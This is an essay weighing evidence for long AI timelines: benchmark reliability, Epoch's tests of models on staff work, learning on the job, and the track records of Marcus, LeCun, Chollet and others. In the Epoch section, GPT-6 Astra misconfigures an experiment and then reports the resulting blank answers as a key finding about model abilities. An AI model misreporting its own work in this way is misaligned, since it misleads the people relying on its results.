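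Errors may not be independent, though. A model with blind spots, which always fails the same three questions in a hundred and never fails the others, would also score 97% on one try. If errors are random, a user can ask each question three times and take the majority answer, which raises accuracy from 97% to 99.7% per question, and the chance of getting all ten variants right from 74% to about 97%. Voting doesn't help with a blind spot, because the model gives the same wrong answer each time. It also works only for short answers, because a user can't take a majority vote among three research reports.

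Looking back on 2025, Marcus wrote that LLMs still weren't reliable and that AI agents hadn't turned out to be either. A year later that was still true, although errors had become much rarer.

### Humanity's First Exam

The best measurement of reliability on easy questions comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study that tested 18 models, without tools, on 544 prompts arranged in families of four close variants. In one prompt, the model had to count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it had to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

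The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and all five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and across the variants in a family. The highest consistency score was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

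That last figure counts against premise 2, that a failure shows a missing ability. Each of the five models could answer some questions in every family, although some models may have been unable to answer a particular variant. The failures support premise 1 only if passing means being right every time.

The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. The questions are therefore not a fair sample of easy questions, and a model that fails 14% of these families presumably fails a far smaller share of the easy questions people ask it in practice.

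However, the filter was not very strict. Five models with four tries each gave 20 answers per question. If every model had a 97% chance of getting a question right on each try, at least one of the 20 answers would still be wrong about 46% of the time. Many questions may have got into the exam because of one random slip. Rerunning such questions tends to produce better scores even if the models haven't improved, as Davis and Marcus had pointed out about Alexander's reruns. The fairest use of the exam is to compare models released after the researchers chose the questions.

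Kelly and colleagues aimed for tasks that most people can do, which is a lower standard than the one they set for the models. Someone who can count mugs might still miscount once in 16 pictures.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning also helped much less with pictures than with text, probably because reasoning can only use what the network has extracted from the image. If the network hasn't detected which mugs are steaming, writing another thousand tokens won't help. The problem resembles the one with the letters in "strawberry", except that a model can get around that one by spelling out a word it knows, and it has no similar way to write out a picture it has misread.

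These visual errors are better evidence than the exam's other errors for premise 4, that more scaling will not supply the missing ability. More computation at answer time, which is one kind of scaling, did little to reduce them. They also fit LeCun's view that systems trained mostly on text have a poor grasp of the physical world. But premise 3, that general intelligence needs the missing ability, is doubtful in this case, since blind people are as intelligent as anyone else. The exam also excluded tools, so it doesn't show how well a model would do if it could enlarge part of the picture and look again.

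### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, the group behind FrontierMath, tested whether models could do the work of its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, from October. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

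Epoch graded the models' submissions against the standards it uses for employees. A score of 100% on a task would mean that Epoch could safely hand it to the model. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission if a person had handed it in.

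GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Few experienced researchers would make that mistake, because a sudden batch of blank answers usually means something is wrong with the setup. In the design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer had made a simple one.

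In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models reached the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

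The 17-point gap between two models that tie on the index suggests that ordinary benchmarks don't measure something important about work. But there are so few tasks that a couple of lucky or unlucky attempts could account for much of the gap. Luck could also explain much of the rise in Anthropic's best score from 65% to 82% between the two rounds, and the rounds may not be strictly comparable.

An average of 82% with no task passed is what one should expect when a task has many requirements. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each with a probability of 82%, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it would do so 60% of the time. A model can therefore improve steadily for a long time while failing nearly every task, then start to pass many within a short period. This has already happened with a basic chart-making task, which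 Epoch dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

The Epoch results support premise 1 strongly, because the graders knew exactly what good work looked like and the models had the background they needed. They also make premise 3 more plausible than most puzzles do, since noticing that an experiment has gone wrong is part of almost any intellectual job. They provide much less evidence about premises 4 and 5. When Epoch's Anson Ho tried to automate his own tasks in February, AI failed all of them, but he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

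### Progress outside checkable domains

Marcus argues that reasoning models improve mainly in domains where a machine can check whether an answer is right. If he is right, such failures should persist mostly in other domains. His reason, which is sound but limited, is that a program can score millions of proofs or pieces of code but cannot tell whether a research plan is any good.

In its strong form, the theory implies that models stop improving outside these domains. The best evidence against this comes from the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio. Human judges compare an agent's work on each project with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept the agent's version. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent completed 2.5% of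 the projects to that standard when the index came out in late 2025. GPT-5.5 later reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%.

The newer models ran in stronger harnesses, so part of the gain may come from better elicitation. The index also includes some data analysis and web programming, where a model can check much of its own work. Fable 5 still failed about five projects in six. In July, The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported that models scored below 25% on another test of job tasks, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, ran across more than 50 industries. Companies have released stronger models since then.

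*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization. It also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but they still do poorly on those tasks. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

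It is hard to say how much slower progress is outside checkable domains, because the measures can't be converted into each other. METR's time horizon grew from one hour to as much as 27 hours in 20 months, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in less time. Client acceptance is also all-or-nothing, so it can hide a lot of improvement in work that is not yet good enough.

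Automatic checks help, but models also fail at some tasks that have them. A program can easily grade a count of coffee mugs, for example, if someone has labeled the pictures. Winning a video game is just as easy to check, and Epoch has tested models on Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which players build a deck of cards. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the highest difficulty, the best model won 20% of runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

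The finding that models prefer their own output to better human work supports Marcus's argument more strongly than the scores do. Research reports have no equivalent of a proof checker, so a model has to judge its own drafts. A model that cannot recognize its best draft gains little from writing more of them, and it is also a poor grader for training other models. Developers can use human graders instead, but people are slow and expensive, and they too can mistake a persuasive report for a good one.

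The strong form of Marcus's theory is therefore false, but there is good evidence for a weaker form, that models do better where a machine can check the answers. The weaker form is a reason to doubt that success in mathematics will carry over quickly to management or biology. It supports premise 4 if scaling includes reinforcement learning. It supports premise 5, that the missing ability is many years away, only if the gap is closing slowly, and a sixfold rise in about a year isn't slow progress.

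### Learning on the job

In 2024, Dwarkesh Patel pressed Chollet on how hard it would be to make models reason. By June 2025 he had doubts of his own, and argued in his essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that LLMs don't accumulate skill from experience as an employee does. He had spent more than a hundred hours getting them to do small jobs for his podcast, such as cleaning up transcripts and choosing clips, and rated their work five out of ten. A human assistant might start at that level too, but would notice what he corrected and be far more useful after six months, whereas the LLMs didn't improve.

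Patel compared users who keep improving a prompt to a teacher who tries to teach the saxophone through written instructions. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing how it sounds and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away after the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one. No student would play well from the instructions alone, however carefully the teacher refined them.

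Models do learn within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its suggestions became useful after he had rewritten a few paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. He considered having the model keep a running summary, but expected this to work poorly outside programming because much of what employees learn is hard to put into words.

This is a better argument for long timelines than most of the puzzles were. It makes premise 3 easy to defend, since hardly anyone is good at a job on the first day. It also supports premise 4, because a larger network whose parameters don't change during use will forget just as much. But Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does, so he wasn't claiming that the problem would take many decades.

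Most of what companies have built since then works through text. Chatbots keep notes about their users from one conversation to the next, and harnesses summarize long records. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play in ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence of learning within a task, but a game takes far less time than six months in an office, and its rules are easy to write down.

A developer can also train a model further on the tasks it is given during use, as Jack Cole's team did with ARC puzzles. This is harder with office work because it offers few examples and no automatic score, and because training a network on new material can damage its existing skills.

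Epoch's tests offer some indirect evidence. Hong and colleagues found that models were worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined tasks, and new employees learn much of a job from examples. But the test gave each model one attempt, so it measured something like a first day at work, and Epoch didn't report how a new employee would do on the same tasks. Some of the 18 points Fable 5.2 was missing might be due to inexperience rather than poor judgment.

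By November 2026, Patel expected superintelligence, AI that does nearly everything better than people, by 2030. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers this change of mind and several others. Many people were then reconsidering their timelines in response to a METR report on Anthropic. According to that report, as summarized in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent more of it.

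The METR report weakens Patel's 2025 argument, though it does not show that anyone has solved the problem of learning on the job. If models that cannot learn on the job already speed up AI research, they can help find a way to do it, which makes premise 5 harder to defend. Patel also wrote in 2025 that an AI able to learn on the job could quickly become superintelligent, because its copies could work in thousands of jobs at once and pool what they learned. On that view, the time until superintelligence depends mainly on how soon someone builds such an AI.

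One reason for caution is that the report covers only one company. Another is that part of the evidence for the faster pace is progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rated GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 about equal even though they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. Mowshowitz thinks people are right to shorten their timelines but worries that some are overreacting.

### Differences of kind and of degree

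Whether these failures support long timelines depends partly on whether models lack something that people have or just have less of it. Reliability looks like a matter of degree. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a dozen representative models consistently got 18.6% to 92.4% of families right, depending on the model, but each scored at least 98.5% when one success in several tries was enough. If they all lacked a component that reliability requires, we would expect even the best model's consistency to be low.

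Failures of visual perception are harder to classify. Models that misread a neon sign usually read other signs correctly, which suggests a difference of degree. But extra reasoning helps only a little, which suggests that the remaining errors come from a part of the system that reasoning doesn't affect. Developers can train that part separately, using pictures with known answers, which are easy to produce.

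Judgment on open-ended work has improved from a very low level, as the freelance projects show. METR found that none of the AI-designed evaluations was useful. This could mean that models lack some ability to tell which questions matter, or that their designs were mediocre in many small ways, like a first-year student's. Either problem would produce a count of zero, so Epoch's partial scores are more informative. They suggest that models meet many of the requirements of good work but miss others, including some of the most important.

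Learning on the job is the strongest candidate for a difference in kind between people and models. A person's brain changes with every week of work, while a deployed model's parameters usually stay fixed until its developer trains it again. But employers care whether the work improves, and by that standard the difference may be one of degree, since good notes and a long memory already let models improve during a task. Better note-taking will close most of the gap if most of what an employee learns can be captured in notes. Patel argued in 2025 that it can't. If that is right, models will have to change their parameters as they work, and no one has publicly shown a leading model doing that over months of an ordinary job.

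## Whether the skeptics made testable predictions

The leading skeptics made testable predictions, and most of their one-year forecasts came true. They made far fewer predictions about how long AGI would take, the kind premise 5 requires.

A testable prediction includes a task, a deadline, a judge and an outcome that would count against the forecaster. "Deep learning is hitting a wall" includes none of these, whereas Alexander and Vitor's bet on image composition had all four, so even Marcus could agree on who had won.

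A correct forecast also counts for more when more informed people expected the opposite. Under one common scoring rule, a forecaster who gave probability *q* to what happened, when other informed people gave it *p*, earns log₂(*q*/*p*) points. Suppose others are 97% sure that chatbots will still make things up next year, and a skeptic is 99% sure. If they do, the skeptic earns 0.03 points. If others give an event a 24% chance, the skeptic gives it 90% and it happens, the skeptic earns 1.9 points, as much as from about 65 of the safer forecasts. If it doesn't happen, the skeptic loses 2.9 points. Skeptics rarely stated probabilities, so nobody can calculate their scores, but even a long list of correct forecasts may earn few points.

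### Marcus on GPT-4 and on 2024

In December 2022, three months before OpenAI released GPT-4, Marcus published seven predictions about it. He expected it to keep making foolish errors that nobody could fully foresee. It would solve many specific items from earlier tests but stumble on longer, more complicated problems. It would still hallucinate, stating false things fluently, and programmers would not be able to connect its output reliably to other software. It would not be AGI, and getting AI to do what people want would remain unsolved. He also predicted that LLMs would be only part of the eventual solution, and that within a decade the field would turn from pure scaling to combining LLMs with other techniques.

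The prediction about earlier tests was especially good. GPT-4 answered all fifteen published prompts that Alexander's reader gave it, but still failed the problems that Arkoudas invented. The prediction about connecting models to other software has proved the least accurate, since much of what AI agents now do is run other programs. Two years later, Marcus wrote that the predictions had largely held for every model released in 2024, though the last was still undecided. His assessment is fair, but few informed people had expected GPT-4 to be AGI or free of errors.

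His seven predictions for 2024, which he posted that March, were:

- seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4
- no massive advance, with GPT-5 either absent or disappointing
- price wars
- little to protect any company from its competitors
- no robust solution to hallucinations
- modest lasting adoption by companies
- modest profits, split seven to ten ways

Marcus judged all seven predictions "pretty much right on the money", with o3 as a possible exception. He later asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka scored each prediction by whether it or its opposite better described 2024, and the total was 3.25 out of 7. He gave full marks for price wars and hallucinations, and 0.8 for the lack of protection from competitors. He gave 0.35 for the number of models, because he counted more than twenty, and 0.1 for profits, because the chipmaker Nvidia was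 earning enormous sums from AI. He gave nothing for corporate adoption, which he thought was among the fastest of any technology in American history, or for the absence of a massive advance, because reasoning models emerged that year.

Marcus called this an uncharitable reading. He said that Habryka had invented his own definition of profits, and that trying out a product isn't the same as adopting it. He was most annoyed to get no credit for his GPT-5 prediction, because he had named the model explicitly when nearly everyone thought its release was imminent. The record partly supports him. In January 2024 a prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 coming out before 2025 at 76%, and OpenAI didn't release it until August 2025. His GPT-5 prediction was the boldest of the seven and, taken literally, it was right.

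But the prediction mentioned GPT-5 only in parentheses, to explain "no massive advance". Some of Habryka's readers sided with Marcus because they doubted that reasoning models were very important. That was reasonable in 2025, but it is much harder to believe given what later reasoning models did in planning, unfamiliar games and mathematics.

One reader suggested a more precise prediction, that no system released in 2024 would improve on GPT-4 through larger-scale pretraining as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. That would have been clearly correct, but the reader thought hardly any knowledgeable person would have disputed it. Marcus's original prediction was bold mostly because it was vague about what kind of advance he was ruling out.

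### Twenty-five predictions for 2025, and the next year's

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence. A year later he counted sixteen of the seventeen high-confidence ones as correct, without naming the one he had got wrong. Nine of the seventeen concern business, law or the use of AI at work, such as continuing copyright lawsuits, little regulation in the United States and AI replacing less than a tenth of the workforce. Four concern reliability. Only two concern what AI could do at its best: that no humanoid robot would be remotely as capable as Rosie, the robot maid in *The Jetsons*, and that no single system would solve more than four of ten tasks from a bet he had just made. Another is that AGI would not arrive that year, and the last combines three forecasts he had made an hour before OpenAI announced o3.

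*2025 in AI predictions*, which grades forecasts by many people, marked the forecast about the ten tasks correct, with AI perhaps able to do one of them. So the high score is probably deserved, although Marcus graded most of the list himself. But it is weak evidence for long timelines, because someone who expected AGI in 2028 could have agreed with nearly the whole list.

The less confident forecasts were bolder and did worse. Marcus suggested that the valuations of major AI companies could start to fall in 2025, but they rose steeply. He had already admitted being "flat out wrong about investors", because he had not been sure that OpenAI would get another large funding round. He also gave himself only partial credit for predicting that 2024 would be the year of AI disillusionment. He suggested, with low confidence, that models might become very good at tasks for which developers could make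 high-quality artificial data, but only slightly better than GPT-4 at other tasks. The first part was an excellent guess, but the second now looks too pessimistic because models have also improved on freelance projects that no machine can grade.

He predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. For 2026, he also expected household robots to be "all demo and very little product" and work on world models and neurosymbolic AI to escalate. He thought people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble. He expected these forecasts to be less accurate than the previous year's because the field had become more open to new ideas.

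By December 2026 the forecast about robots had held up. In September the roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person. Work on world models did grow, as the funding for LeCun's company illustrates. The bubble forecast was wrong, since AI companies were worth far more in late 2026 than in 2025. Marcus had doubted that many people would publicly dispute his forecast about AGI, but by September he was arguing with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about whether GPT-6 Astra already qualified. The forecast still holds by the usual definition of AGI, because models fail at ordinary office work.

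| Kind of forecast | Held up | Failed or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | No versatile household robot; no more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025 | No massive advance in 2024 |
| Reliability | Hallucinations, reasoning errors and unreliable agents in 2025 | None clearly wrong |
| Business | Price wars; no GPT-5 in 2024 | Falling valuations; 2025 as the peak of the bubble; modest adoption in 2024 |
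| AGI dates | None in 2025 | 2026 disputed, 2027 still open |

His forecasts about reliability were by far his most accurate. He has written about the same weaknesses since 2001, and each year he was right that companies had not eliminated them. These were also the easiest forecasts to get right, because one embarrassing error is enough to show that a system isn't fully reliable. Error rates fell over that time, but his forecasts barely addressed how often systems err.

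### Three offers to Musk

In May 2022, Elon Musk wrote that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000, but Musk never replied. Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to do five things: follow a movie, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert user, and translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk would have won if AI could do at least three.

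This offer was much bolder than Marcus's annual lists, judging by later forecasts. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030. They gave 99% for understanding a novel and 90% for translating proofs. If they are right, Marcus would have lost the bet he most wanted Musk to take.

Marcus did better against Musk's shorter deadlines. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025. In August 2026, he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) points out that this is almost the same prediction with a later date. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars each time, and again got no answer.

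### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus found an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They set out their terms on December 30, 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and leave the verdict to a panel of judges whom both accept:

1. Watch a new movie, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarize it without inventions or spoilers.
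2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of the quality of *The New York Times*, with no obvious hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in its world.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
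6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by talking with a non-expert.
7. Write books, fiction and nonfiction, good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same condition.
9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
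10. Translate arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At these odds, Brundage needs a 10/11 chance of winning (about 91%) to break even, and Marcus needs about 9%. They ask readers not to infer from the odds that Marcus lacked confidence.

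The terms are unusually careful. They exclude physical tasks, so that progress in robotics can't decide the result. A task can count even if no company has attempted it, provided the judges conclude that a system could do it with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing power and ten weeks of one person's work. The system can be adjusted somewhat for each task, but using ten separate systems isn't allowed. After a mathematician questioned the last task, the terms were clarified to define success as translating 20 papers out of 20, from different fields, using only results already in formal libraries or that take little extra reading to reach.

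Brundage took the riskier side of his bet with Marcus. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. They had good reason to, because Brundage wins only if AI can do eight of the ten tasks. Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks can be expected of ordinary adults, two need expert ability and four "push to the limits of the most proficient humans". A system that did all six easier tasks would still need to do two that hardly anyone can do. Both men consider eight successes strong evidence of general ability, but seven would be strong evidence too, even though Marcus would win the bet.

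On September 2, 2026, Marcus put the number of tasks AI had done at "approximately zero", and the next day he added that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. The judges appear to have published no ruling on any task since then, but later results in mathematics make zero harder to defend. That autumn, models wrote computer-checked versions of many of their own new proofs. This takes much the same skill as the tenth task, though the task is stricter because it requires success on 20 out of 20 papers by other people. Anthropic's model found its fast algorithm for 3-SAT without human input, and the judges could reasonably count a discovery of that size toward the ninth task.

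The other tasks are less settled. GPT-6 Astra quickly mastered the small games of ARC-AGI-3, but the bet covers almost any video game, and the best model still lost most of its runs of Slay the Spire at the highest difficulty. Marcus still says only people can write Pulitzer-worthy novels. If the judges agree with him about books and screenplays, Brundage needs AI to succeed at all eight other tasks, and Marcus is still more likely to win.

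### LeCun's deadlines

LeCun's best-known forecasts have no date. He claimed that even a "GPT 5000" would never learn what happens to an object on a moving table. This was testable because a single success could refute it, though no amount of time could have confirmed it.

At Davos in January 2025, LeCun said the current approach probably had three to five years left, and that within five years nobody in their right mind would use LLMs of this kind as the central component of an AI system. This is a bold forecast with a deadline between January 2028 and January 2030. By December 2026 there was little sign of it coming true, since every leading system was still built around an LLM. LeCun could still be judged technically right if the models of 2030 differ enough from those of 2025 for people to disagree about whether they are LLMs. Judging the forecast reliably would have required deciding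 in advance how much an LLM can change before it stops being one.

Yann LeCun's predicted dates for human-level AI changed more than his view of LLMs did. In March 2024 he told Lex Fridman that it would take at least a decade and probably much longer. That October he said several years, if not a decade, and remarked that this hardly differed from the prediction of OpenAI's Sam Altman. So in late 2024 LeCun disagreed with Altman mainly about how to reach human-level AI. The five years he mentioned at Brown in 2026 were a deadline for confidence in his own approach, which is even harder to judge than a deadline for building human-level AI.

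### Chollet's revised dates

Chollet handled his testable claim as a forecaster should: he published a test, said what a high score would mean, and changed his mind when models passed it.

After o3's high score in December 2024, François Chollet gave up the claim that such models could not adapt. By August 2025, he said he had shortened his expected wait for AGI from about ten years to about five, or around 2030, because models had begun to show the kind of intelligence ARC was meant to test. The change was notable because *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), a Vox column, describes him as eager to deflate over-optimistic predictions.

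After GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, he again moved his predicted date for AGI earlier. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese report based on an article in The Decoder, quotes him as saying that progress was "twice as fast" as he had expected, but doesn't give his new date. A month later, Afifi-Sabet ran a quote of the day that reprinted his 2024 remark about OpenAI delaying AGI, though the remark no longer reflected his timeline.

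His dates are still a matter of judgment, because the test could show him that an ability had arrived, but its scores can't be converted into a number of years. He also made at least one business forecast like Marcus's. When someone asked in 2025 when the AI bubble would burst, he answered "2026?" and added that what cannot go on forever eventually stops.

### Bets that doubters lost early

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan, who has a long record of winning public bets, gave ChatGPT a midterm from his labor economics course, and it got a D. He then bet the researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would earn an A on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. GPT-4 came out two months later and got an A on a new midterm, with one of the highest scores in the class. Caplan admitted he would probably lose.

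Caplan's exam measured one model on one day. That model could barely pass, so six years seemed like a safe margin for his bet. The bet tested premise 1 almost on its own, without any theory of what the model lacked, and the premise stopped being true with the next release.

In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030 no AI would be able to write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Litt would be the judge. He put up $750 against Besiroglu's $250, so he presumably thought AI's chance of success was below 25%.

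Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Litt conceded in August 2026. No such paper had yet appeared, but OpenAI had just released its ten advances and he expected one soon. He said the models of 2025 had to be missing something, because they already knew everything and a person with that knowledge would certainly have been doing very good mathematics. Some of the missing abilities "turned out to be much easier" to supply than he had expected, and others were unnecessary. He still thinks the models lack many skills that human mathematicians use, but that they can compensate because they are far better than people in other respects. He had also overestimated how general such a model would be. He had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models' good work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do.

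Barnett and Besiroglu had once bet on slower progress. Under the terms given in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they would win if no more than one of several milestones occurred by the end of 2025. The milestones included over 80% on a benchmark of competition mathematics, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a robot that unloads a dishwasher about as fast as a person, and a Tesla that makes fewer than one major driving mistake in 100,000 miles. Models passed 80% on the mathematics benchmark in 2024 and reached a gold-medal score at the Olympiad in 2025, though it is debatable whether that met the exact terms. No robot or Tesla met its milestone, so forecasters would have done well to give separate dates for mathematics and physical tasks.

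### Everyone else's forecasts

Like the skeptics, many other people underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Company leaders were the main group that expected too much, and only slightly. Todd found that when a leader said something would happen in six months, assuming six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

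*2025 in AI predictions* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that most of the forecasts it graded for 2025 had overestimated progress. But it collected striking predictions about the near future, and it notes that people who make those tend to expect a lot. Todd compared whole groups, over a period that included most of 2026, when progress sped up. Both can be right if the typical forecaster underestimated progress while the people who attracted the most attention overestimated it.

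Some of the excited forecasts were plainly wrong. Victor Taelin, a programmer who runs a startup, was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI, which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could, by the end of 2025. The company did not achieve this. A more careful forecast of fast progress was the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI overtakes people within about three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo's (2026) review of their own scenario, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they had revised this figure to about 75%, at which pace a year's predicted progress takes 16 months. They expected progress to be faster than it was, but Litt's bet on mathematics missed by much more.

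When forecasters named a specific task, underestimating AI was often the larger error. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave about 9%. In 2023 the writer Jessica Taylor made a forecast much like Marcus's reply to Alexander, suggesting that by 2025 models might solve one tricky prompt about repeated words but would probably still fail on some similar prompt that was easy for people. She later marked herself wrong and said she had underestimated reasoning models. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast for the end of 2026 that already looked too low in February of that year. Of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 had by then solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

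Other skeptical forecasts remain open. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* describes ARC-AGI-2 as a low bar that AI systems had some hope of clearing within the next few years. They cleared it in about fifteen months. That doesn't refute the 2030 forecast, but it makes the paper's expectations about the pace of progress look doubtful.

### From a missing ability to a number of years

Premise 5 requires a reason to think that whatever is missing will take many years, and Marcus has mostly not offered one. He says that AI will presumably overcome its weaknesses "someday" but that current techniques haven't done so. Each winter he predicts that the next year or two won't be enough to fix them. His implicit reason is that the weak spots he described in 2001 were still there at the end of 2024, so they will probably be there next year.

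Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance that a problem will stay unsolved from how long it has already lasted. It assumes that the problem has the same unknown chance of being solved every year. If the problem has lasted *n* years, the probability that it lasts another *m* is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 23 years, the chance that it lasts one more is 24/25, or 96%, so Marcus was right to be confident about 2025. The chance that it lasts ten more is 24/34, or 71%. Two further correct annual forecasts raise that only to 72%, so his record of correct one-year forecasts is almost no evidence about the next decade. Even 71% is probably too high, because the formula assumes a constant chance of success, while the money and computing power that companies put into these problems have grown enormously since 2001.

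LeCun has more of a theory. He believes that human-level AI needs an architecture that learns how the world works, remembers, reasons and plans, and that researchers keep finding new obstacles after they think they see the way. Seventy years of premature optimism are a good reason to distrust short deadlines. But that history is about whole research programs, so it doesn't show how long any one missing piece will take. Between 2024 and 2026, LLMs got much better at reasoning and planning, two of the abilities he lists, without the kind of new architecture he calls for. His expectation of slow progress has held up much better for robots.

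In 2024, Chollet expected progress to be slow partly because he thought that the success of LLMs had drawn money and attention away from other ideas, and that leading companies had stopped publishing what they found. If nobody was working on the missing ability, it would take a long time to develop. The argument's weakness is that outsiders can't see what a secretive company is working on. OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months after he made this argument. He had to revise his estimate twice in about a year, and it improved because he had tied it to a test and let the results change it.

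Litt's concession shows two ways that predicting a date from a missing ability can go wrong. Developers may add the ability quickly, as they did with reasoning, or a system may reach the goal without it. A skeptic who lists what people can do and models can't has to consider both possibilities for every item. The second is easy to overlook because people are the only example of general intelligence we have.

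Others who expect a long wait acknowledge that their numbers are rough. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in 2025 that the remaining problems were difficult but solvable, and that on balance AGI "just feels like a decade to me". The researcher Steven Byrnes, who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm, usually says 5 to 25 years, but adds that neither he nor anyone else knows when it will arrive. Counted from 2025, the low end of his range is 2030, the same year as Chollet's estimate before he shortened it again.
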